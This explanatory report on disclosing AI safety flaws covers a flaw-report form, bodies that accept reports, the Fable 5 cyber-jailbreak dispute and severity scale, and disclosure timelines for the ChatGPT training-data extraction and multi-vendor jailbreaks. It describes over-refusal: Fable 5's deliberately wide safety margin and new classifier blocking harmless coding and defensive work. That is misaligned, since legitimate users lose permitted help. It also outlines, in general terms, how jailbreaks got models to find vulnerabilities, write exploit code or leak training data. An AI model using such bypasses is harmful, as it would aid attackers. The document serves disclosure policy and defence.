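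| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has harm occurred? | No |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Type of report | Hazard |
| System | Teapot Chat 3, standard mode, through its website |
| Time and place | 4 November 2026, 10:00 to 11:30, United Kingdom |
| Description | The model answers in English when asked about tea in Welsh. Its help page promises an answer in the language of the question. |
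| Steps to reproduce | Open a new conversation and ask in Welsh how long to brew green tea. |
| Frequency | 14 of 50 attempts in Welsh; none of 50 in French |
| People affected | Welsh speakers |
| Severity | Low for individuals; low for society |
| Potential policy violation | None known |
| Evidence | Transcripts of all 100 conversations |
| Other systems | Kettle Chat 2 gave an English answer in 9 of 50 attempts. |
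| Publication | Not yet public; the reporter plans to write a blog post. |
| Send to | The developers of both chatbots |

The French results are included because they suggest that the problem affects particular languages, which gives engineers somewhere to start. The separate ratings for individuals and society came from academics who pointed out that a small fault can matter a lot when it affects millions of people. The entry on publication helps staff decide how urgently to act. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical, but only Google's form and one other collected it.

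The form says "potential policy violation" because people thought the phrase "policy violations" in an earlier draft made it sound as if the reporter was admitting to wrongdoing. The new wording is less intimidating, but reporting a jailbreak still means admitting to one.

Anonymity is similarly limited. Reporters can leave out their contact details, but FLARE-AI also has an optional field for session identifiers, which let a company find a conversation in its records. Supplying one makes the flaw easier to investigate but probably reveals which account the reporter used. A promise not to suspend researchers would remove most of this dilemma, but a reporting form can't provide one.

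### How its designers tested it

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most saw demonstrations of early versions, answered questions or discussed the design. Security researchers also used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found.

In these sessions, the team found that some terms were ambiguous, that people who didn't know which model they had used had to guess, and that there was nowhere to explain an uploaded file. It fixed all three problems. It also found that people sending reports wanted a short form, while those receiving them wanted as much detail as possible. The form has few compulsory fields, a compromise that favours the senders, so companies will sometimes have to write back for more information.

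The tests show that the designers listened to users and improved the form, but not that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. The comparison with 12 other systems is also weaker evidence than it seems, because FLARE-AI's designers chose the categories of information to compare. FLARE-AI covers 22 categories, and the next best system, a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, covers 21.

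A tool that sends one report to dozens of organisations could also spread bad reports more efficiently. Security researchers warned the team that people might submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and recommended software that recognises near-duplicates. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system if it lacks proper controls. They also note that machine-readable reports will help large companies more than small ones, which may have no one to connect the software. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems, but this does not commit them to acting on the reports they receive.

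### Who else accepts reports

The student could also take her report to an organisation that doesn't sell AI models. The table lists the main ones that Longpre and colleagues examined in the second half of 2025.

| Organisation | Reports it accepts | What it can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), Carnegie Mellon University | Security vulnerabilities, including those in AI software | Coordinate repairs among several companies; publish a notice |
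| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Cybersecurity incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | Support the response; analyse the threat |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Study methods of attack and defence |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures, vulnerabilities and harms | Publish them in a searchable database |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, mainly ones covered by news media | Publish them and track trends |
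| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies | Publish them in a database |
| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Flaws in AI models that it lists | Pay a reward; contact the affected company |

None of these organisations regulates AI models, so they can't make a provider answer a report, fix a flaw, restore an account or refrain from suing. The databases exert influence mainly through publicity, which is useful when a company has ignored a flaw but risky when a jailbreak still works.

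CERT/CC has the most relevant experience with flaws that affect several companies, because it has coordinated repairs to shared software for many years. It also accepts anonymous reports. But its form is for security vulnerabilities, so it would suit a report about an attack that makes an AI agent leak data much better than one about a chatbot that gives biased advice. The phishing jailbreak falls between the two, so the student would have to ask CERT/CC whether it would accept the report.

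The AI Incident Database would be a poor choice for her now, since the flaw has harmed nobody and no newspaper has covered it. It would be more suitable if criminals later used the same method and the press reported it. Mozilla's programme, 0DIN, might pay her, but she would have to check what it accepts for each model. For Claude Fable 5, for example, it excludes jailbreaks about illegal drugs.

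A regulator could have real power over a provider, but FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the form any particular regulator requires. Its designers describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance, and note that some recipients already have ways to forward reports to the authorities.

The companies could also solve part of the problem among themselves. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that it helped to found, announced plans in 2026 to share information with a broader range of organisations outside its formal membership. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this will include jailbreaks reported by the public. If it does, a report emailed to one member's safety mailbox could eventually reach the rest of the industry. Until then, a researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models should assume that each company will learn about it only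 if she reports it to them directly.

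## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and what did the Fable 5 case show?

The AI industry has no agreed way to judge how dangerous a reported jailbreak is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic then proposed a severity scale, on which this jailbreak would probably get the lowest rating. The evidence for that rating comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

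### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its scheme for helping trusted companies secure their software. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

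Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had its researchers test Fable 5 that week. They found that the model would identify software vulnerabilities if they presented the task as routine maintenance.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's most advanced models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

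Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details.

The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

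Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

Amazon probably told Anthropic before the government acted, but the date and channel are not publicly known. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call, but give no date or source. Three days before their account, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic's own timeline does not mention this contact.

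Some indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic had the report before the order. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, for her opinion of the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that nobody expected the order when she got the report. Kahn relates that an unnamed source also suggested to Axios that consulting her may have helped to cause the order, which is possible only if Anthropic consulted her before the order.

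Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* discussed a report, so the company had one by that evening. The report apparently didn't come from the government, which Anthropic said had given it only verbal evidence.

Even if Amazon wrote to Anthropic on the day of the release, Anthropic had only three days to respond before the order. The usual rules of coordinated disclosure would have given it much longer before publication, but Amazon told a government instead of publishing, and those rules give little guidance on when a finder should do that.

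Amazon may not have volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If the government did ask, it is harder to accuse Amazon of bypassing Anthropic.

### The government's case

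The letter did not explain the national security concern, so the government's reasons come from officials' later statements. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

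There is a sensible argument for taking the bypass seriously. Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, so the public release depended on the safeguards. Someone got past one of them within three days. That Friday, officials could not know whether a worse bypass would follow, and one official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos' level. If they were worried about what else Fable 5 might do, learning that weaker models could find the same bugs would not have reassured them much.

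The other reported reasons are less convincing. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, according to Nolan. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. It also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may have given officials an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do.

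Politics may also have played a part, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order, CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

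### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It said that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could write code that did the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

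The exploit code is the most awkward part of Anthropic's account. On 12 June the company described only the discovery of a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the code on 30 June, but still called what the jailbreak had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5 should refuse, however, put exploit development among the high-risk uses. Haiku 4.5 can also write the demonstration exploit, so it probably helped nobody much, but the jailbreak did produce more than Anthropic's first statement suggested.

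Moussouris thought the order was a mistake. According to Luta Security, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Turning the model's answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She argued that defenders need a model to find bugs, fix them and check the fixes, so Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

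She is the best outside source on the report, and believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read it. But Anthropic chose her, and she describes reading the paper, not repeating the experiments. The tests she describes also don't rule out the most worrying possibility, that the same bypass would let Fable 5 find a serious, unknown flaw in real software.

About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by the security specialist Alex Stamos, pointing out that other companies' models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. The letter is well-informed opinion about AI and bug-finding in general, but it is not a check on Amazon's report, which Moussouris said her colleagues had not read.

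Nobody outside Anthropic is publicly known to have repeated its comparison with weaker models. The closest thing to an official check comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the comparison. The government's decision to lift the controls does not settle whether the comparison was right, because by then Anthropic had changed the safeguards and promised closer cooperation.

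### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one specific technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But providers monitor for this kind of repeated request, and the attacker might get nothing useful.

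Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests it thought were harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The open letter said security professionals were joking about these restrictions on launch day. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

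The public seems to have gained little safety in return. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the attacker may get much the same answer. If the finding was minor, as Anthropic said, the repair mainly inconvenienced programmers to get the model back on the market. A classifier aimed at one technique may not be enough if the finding was in fact serious.

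### The proposed severity scale

While the models were offline, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were discussing a joint framework for deciding when a jailbreak was seriously dangerous. On 30 June Anthropic outlined a framework it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the partners also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

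After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller version, which it called an early draft. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that makes experts significantly faster. If many of the results are wrong and it takes an expert to sort them, the score is lower.
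- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

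The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but it can't be lower. This makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result, although it could still assign the scores leniently.

There is one exception to the adding up. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0.

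### Scoring two jailbreaks

The table compares Amazon's finding with a hypothetical universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to plan break-ins, write working exploits and hide the traces, on almost any kind of system. The prompt usually works the first time, and the researcher who found it has told only the provider. The entries are estimates based on the published descriptions, not official scores.

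| | Amazon's finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None or very little, if weaker models can do the same | Very high |
| Breadth | Moderate: several vulnerabilities, but few kinds of task | Very high |
| Ease of weaponisation | Mixed: the request is simple, but the test scripts took manual work | Very high |
| Discoverability | High: the request resembles ordinary work, and the press has described it | Very low until somebody publishes it |
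| Likely level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

Amazon's finding gets CJS-0 only because of the first row. If an assessor decided that Fable 5 had given attackers even a slight advantage over other models, the other scores would count too, and some of them are high. The scale would therefore have focused the argument in June on one question that both sides could test, which is what weaker models can do with the same code, but it would not have ended the argument.

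Officials could also have objected that this was the wrong question, because the scale grades what a jailbreak has been shown to unlock and they were apparently worried about what might come next. Grading the evidence is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, because several minor bypasses in the first week might be a warning even if each scores zero.

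The scale also works poorly for flaws that several companies' models share. The draft measures capability gain against whatever is publicly available, including other AI models. If a new jailbreak worked on every leading model, each provider could argue that its own model added nothing beyond the others, even though attackers had gained a great deal from all of them together. The final version should probably exclude from this baseline anything that an attacker can get only by using the same jailbreak on another model.

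Counting discoverability towards severity creates a different problem. The universal jailbreak scores higher if the researcher publishes it than if they keep it quiet. This fairly reflects how urgent the danger is, but it means a company could treat a discreet researcher's report as less pressing than a careless researcher's.

### Comparison with CVSS

Software companies already have a standard for judging severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores security flaws from 0 to 10. The main part of the score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account, and how much damage they could do to the system and its data. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and the two use the same names for their levels.

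CVSS and Anthropic's CJS scale treat the passage of time very differently. A flaw's base CVSS score should stay the same whatever tools attackers have, although assessors can make separate adjustments, for instance if working exploits are in circulation. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, got the maximum score of 10 in December 2021 and still has it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

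Both scores make sense because they measure different things. A company that never patched Log4Shell is as exposed as it was in 2021, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken AI model to find the vulnerability. A moving baseline is right for jailbreaks, but a score may then be out of date within months, so it needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared.

CVSS scores are also easier for outsiders to check. The formula is public, so a researcher, a vendor and the people who run a public database can each score the same flaw and compare results. To score a jailbreak's capability gain, a researcher would have to try the same task on several companies' models, and she might lose her accounts for doing so.

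Anthropic's draft names no outside body to assign or review scores. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the comparison of universal jailbreaks discussed earlier, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to his organisation's reports but dispute how severe the flaws are. He says they also decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. A shared scale would at least force a company to say which of the four scores it disagreed with, but a company with the final say could still overrule the researchers.

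Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks. It would need new definitions for biology, and it would not work for bias or self-harm because there is no attacker whose abilities could be measured.

It is not known whether Amazon, Microsoft or Google has started using the scale, or whether the partners have agreed on a later version. Anthropic invited other model developers to join, but OpenAI was not among the companies it named. Without OpenAI, the scale would be much less useful for flaws that affect several companies' models.

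### The new reporting programme

On 30 June Anthropic also announced a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's other bounties did not cover cyber jailbreaks. However, neither of its two announcements mentions payment, a safe harbour, protection from account suspension or a deadline for replies.

Anthropic's description of its cyber classifiers suggests what the programme might accept. It lists phishing that delivers malware as a prohibited use but places scams without malware outside the classifiers' scope. The doctoral student's phishing jailbreak would therefore probably qualify only if the emails were meant to infect the recipient's computer. Anthropic also isn't interested in ways to make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it publishes those prompts itself.

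Anthropic promised to set up a team to watch around the clock its main channels for jailbreak reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so very few reports are likely to lead to such a quick response.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government when it learns of a significant jailbreak, and to share the safeguards it builds in response. Officials may therefore hear about a serious flaw that a researcher reports to the company. Anthropic did not say whether it would tell them who had found the flaw.

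The new form would have been unlikely to prevent the events of June. Anthropic probably knew about Amazon's finding before the order, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was and who should decide. The case is also a poor guide to how ordinary researchers fare. Few of them work for one of Anthropic's largest investors or have a chief executive who can call the Treasury Secretary, and a student would have nobody to appeal to if Anthropic considered their report minor.

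Anthropic reasonably showed the report to an outside specialist, Moussouris, but her opinion was unlikely to persuade the administration, which most needed persuading. According to Kahn, an official told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". An independent reviewer agreed on by the company and the government before the model came out might have helped more, because neither could easily have dismissed the result.

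Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the order might discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. It might also make them warier of outside testers, because a company could lose its main product over a finding it considers trivial.

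## When should a model safety flaw be made public?

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw usually gives the vendor a fixed period to fix it before publishing. A fixed period also makes sense for most model safety flaws, at least for publishing that the flaw exists and how serious it is. Publishing the method of exploiting it at the same time is harder to justify, because the provider may never fully fix the flaw and the method may also work on other companies' models. If a flaw could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, the method should probably stay secret permanently.

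### Why security researchers set deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a "90+30" policy (Willis, 2025). The vendor has 90 days to repair a bug before Project Zero publishes the details. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero allows 30 more days for users to install the repair.

The coordination centre CERT/CC normally waits 45 days and then publishes a flaw whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that a shorter period would not produce faster repairs, because large organisations already find 45 days tough, and that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may put the public at risk for no benefit. According to the policy, CERT/CC sets a deadline because, if no responsible body publishes, the people who find flaws often feel they have to do it themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC tends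 to publish sooner if a threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires difficult changes, such as to an operating system's core.

This arrangement works well when the vendor can repair the flaw, the repair lasts, no other company's product has the same flaw, and users can install the repair. None of these conditions is safe to assume for an AI model. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* acknowledges that it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in an AI system would mean.

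### ChatGPT's training data

The best-documented test of the 90-day period on a model began on 11 July 2023, when Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper and noticed that a type of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. He and his colleagues worked out why on 31 July, when they found long passages of the output in a public dataset and realised that ChatGPT was reproducing text from its training data. According to the group's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

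The flaw seriously threatened privacy. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200, and the output often included real contact details. By November they thought it was safe to publish, partly because the attack had not worked on any other company's live model they had tested. They also wanted to warn businesses against using language models for private data without extreme safeguards, and businesses could not act on that warning while the paper was secret.

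The embargo mainly hid what the odd behaviour meant, because the behaviour itself was already public. In early August, before OpenAI had the draft, several other researchers independently found it, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They did not realise that the text came from the training data.

OpenAI responded by filtering the prompts. After publication, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was flagging the researchers' request as a violation of its terms, so anyone who repeated the experiment risked a warning. The filter may not have covered every way of accessing the model. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter who tried the prompt through Microsoft's Azure service still got similar behaviour but could not confirm that the text came from the training data.

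The repair was also incomplete on OpenAI's own service. In January 2024, engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, found that a variation of the attack got past the filter and worked on GPT-4 as well as the older model in the 2023 paper. According to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), they reported the gap on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days. OpenAI had extended the filter by 29 January and let them publish on 19 March, 55 days after the report.

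### What an embargo can achieve for a model

Nasr and his colleagues distinguish between an exploit, which is a particular attack, and the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. OpenAI could block their exploit with a filter, but it is much harder to fix the vulnerability, which was that ChatGPT had memorised some of its training data and unusual prompts could extract it. The Dropbox case shows the difference, since a different exploit used the same vulnerability two months after the first paper.

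An embargo that lasts until the provider has fixed the vulnerability might therefore never end. A more realistic embargo would give the provider time to block the known exploit and look for obvious variations. This may take weeks rather than months, since OpenAI extended its filter in five days, although one case is weak evidence. By CERT/CC's reasoning, a flaw that requires retraining could justify a longer wait, because retraining is a hard change. The researcher would still need to set a publication date and, on publication, explain which attacks the provider had blocked and which still worked.

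Project Zero's extra 30 days matter less for a chatbot, because the provider can change its own service for every user at once. Other companies that build on the model may take longer. CERT/CC notes that an AI system can be hard to update if it depends on a specific model from someone else. Those companies need early warning more than they need a long embargo.

An old flaw could also return in a later model. Documented examples are hard to find, but the risk follows from how providers make repairs. A provider that fixed the flaw with a filter has to apply it to each new model, and a fix made through additional training may not work as well on a new model. A longer embargo would not help, but a public record of the method would let outsiders test each new release for the flaw. The provider should keep the original prompts for its own tests in any case.

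Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are the hardest to repair. The developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have. An embargo gives businesses that run the model time to add their own filters or switch to another model. After that, there is no repair to wait for, and more secrecy helps only if attackers would not have found the flaw themselves.

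How much harm disclosure could do depends on the flaw. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, instructions for removing the restrictions from Meta's Llama models are already online, so one more Llama jailbreak would be of little extra use to an attacker. A method for extracting private data from other companies' products built on Llama could do much more damage. Breitenbach and Wood warned that their attack also worked on many popular open models, and told organisations that run such models to build their own defences.

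### One report to seven companies

In spring 2025, CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots. David Kuszmar reported the first, which affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which affected all eight except Meta's. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April, lists when the centre notified each company and whether the company sent a statement.

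| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC but described the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not a fault in the system's architecture. It said the supposedly leaked internal information in the report was a hallucination, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. Microsoft is not in the list of companies, even though the note names Copilot as affected.

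The other companies may have responded to the report even though their entries are blank. CERT/CC wrote in the same note that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but did not name them. In an earlier note about ChatGPT, it had quoted an OpenAI spokesperson even though the entry for OpenAI recorded no statement. Users therefore could not tell which chatbots were still vulnerable, although anyone could now read an outline of both methods.

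The timetable was also uneven. X had 17 days to protect its chatbot Grok, about a third of the time OpenAI had. A separate deadline for each company would have been fairer to X, but the first publication would have exposed every other company with the same flaw. It is better to notify all the companies on the same day and set a single publication date, with some allowance for the slowest. To do this, the researcher first has to find out which models the jailbreak works on.

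CERT/CC judged the two jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, but thought they were more dangerous because they affected so many services. The number of services affected can be a reason for a longer embargo, because more companies have to act, or for a shorter one, because more people are likely to discover the method independently. The 2023 case suggests that independent discovery is a serious possibility, since other researchers noticed that flaw within weeks.

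### Three positions on publication

Project Zero and CERT/CC publish flaws after a fixed period of 45 or 90 days, so that vendors have a fair chance to repair a flaw but cannot keep it secret. The deadline also protects researchers from vendors that keep asking for more time. Until it passes, users don't know about the flaw and may go on trusting an unsafe product. Once it passes, attackers also learn about the flaw. This is a bigger drawback for models than for most software, because an incomplete repair may leave close variations of the published method working.

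OpenAI and Anthropic want researchers to wait for the company's agreement before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic's policies set no deadline for giving it. The companies argue that only they can tell whether a repair works. Waiting protects customers from early publication, and the Dropbox case shows that the process can go smoothly, since OpenAI agreed well before the 90 days were up.

The wait to publish can also last much longer than the researcher expects. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' data. OpenAI paid him $2,000, and Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed, but he says OpenAI had still not approved his case study for publication because it had not finished its analysis after the fix. This is one researcher's account, and it concerns leaked data rather than a jailbreak. A company has good reason to check such a fix carefully,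 but without a deadline, it decides when the affected users hear about the problem.

Waiting for a company's agreement before publishing a flaw can leave everyone outside the company uninformed, including competitors whose models have the same flaw. If a flaw affects seven companies and all must agree, the slowest one determines the publication date, but if one company's agreement is enough, publication can expose the other six.

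A compromise is to publish the existence and severity of a flaw but withhold the method. Google's Project Zero has done something similar since July 2025. About a week after it reports a bug, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date of its 90-day deadline. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It aims to warn companies that depend on the faulty component and to let the public see how long repairs take. The public list of these reports, *Reporting Transparency*, was still in use on 3 November 2026. But Project Zero does not publish a severity rating at this stage, and it still releases the technical details at the deadline.

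*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, goes further by withholding the dangerous details with no set end date. The public version contains cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. Affected providers and peer reviewers can get the full transcripts in confidence. The researchers also offer them a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint for checking later that nobody has altered the restricted files.

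Publishing a flaw but restricting the details protects the public from a ready-made attack while still revealing that a problem exists. However, other researchers can't repeat the work, so they have to trust the author's judgement of how serious the flaw is. Customers can be left uninformed too. *Unvalidated Trust* restricts the key that links each tested model to its provider, so a business reading the public version can't tell whether it is using one of the models that failed. A notice that names the product, as Project Zero's does, is much more useful to customers.

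Even a short notice can help an attacker by showing where to look. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has a section on how partial information can help adversaries. The risk may be greater with chatbots, because people can try out guesses in plain language without programming skill. A notice that gives only the product, the type of harm and the success rate reveals fairly little, but one that also describes the general approach, as CERT/CC's April 2025 notice did, may be enough for a patient reader to reconstruct the jailbreak.

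For most model flaws, it is probably best to set a fixed date for publishing the flaw's existence and severity, and to decide separately when to publish the method for reproducing it. Some methods can be published on the same date. If a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, the method is to ask it the same question once for a woman and once for a man, and publishing that harms nobody. If a jailbreak reliably produces working malware on several models, there is good reason to withhold the prompt for as long as it works on any of them.

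### Biological and chemical weapons

CERT/CC's policy would probably bring publication forward for an especially serious threat. Early publication makes sense for software because a warned user can switch off the program or disconnect the machine. That reason does not apply to a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A warning gives the potential victims, who may never have used the model, no way to protect themselves, and the published method could help an attacker.

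The severity of these flaws is a reason to withhold the method. No fixed waiting period makes the method safe to release, since even a repaired jailbreak can remain dangerous. The researcher should also not publish the model's answers, and should keep as few copies of them as possible.

Once the provider has blocked the known attack, a researcher can safely reveal that the flaw existed and how long the repair took, unless a bounty's confidentiality terms forbid it. Before then, a public notice could attract attackers to a still-vulnerable model, so a short delay is reasonable.

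A deadline for publishing the method would not put pressure on a slow provider here, because a responsible researcher would not publish it even if the deadline passed. The most obvious alternative source of pressure is a government body that already tests models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. But governments don't treat all reports alike. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to export controls within about a day, while heise online reported that the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest when Kuszmar brought them an earlier ChatGPT jailbreak.

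### When nobody answers

Kuszmar found that earlier jailbreak, known as Time Bandit, in November 2024. According to heise online, he contacted OpenAI soon afterwards, and it referred him to Bugcrowd. Another attempt, with the news site BleepingComputer, also failed. He then turned to CERT/CC, which got through to OpenAI.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published on 30 January 2025, 45 days later. OpenAI thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings, and CERT/CC wrote that the company had mitigated the flaw. However, SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reported that the jailbreak still worked at around that time. CERT/CC's involvement got Kuszmar a reply and a publication date, but apparently not a complete fix. It would have been safer for CERT/CC to leave out its fairly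 detailed description of the method, which could reportedly still produce instructions for making weapons or drugs.

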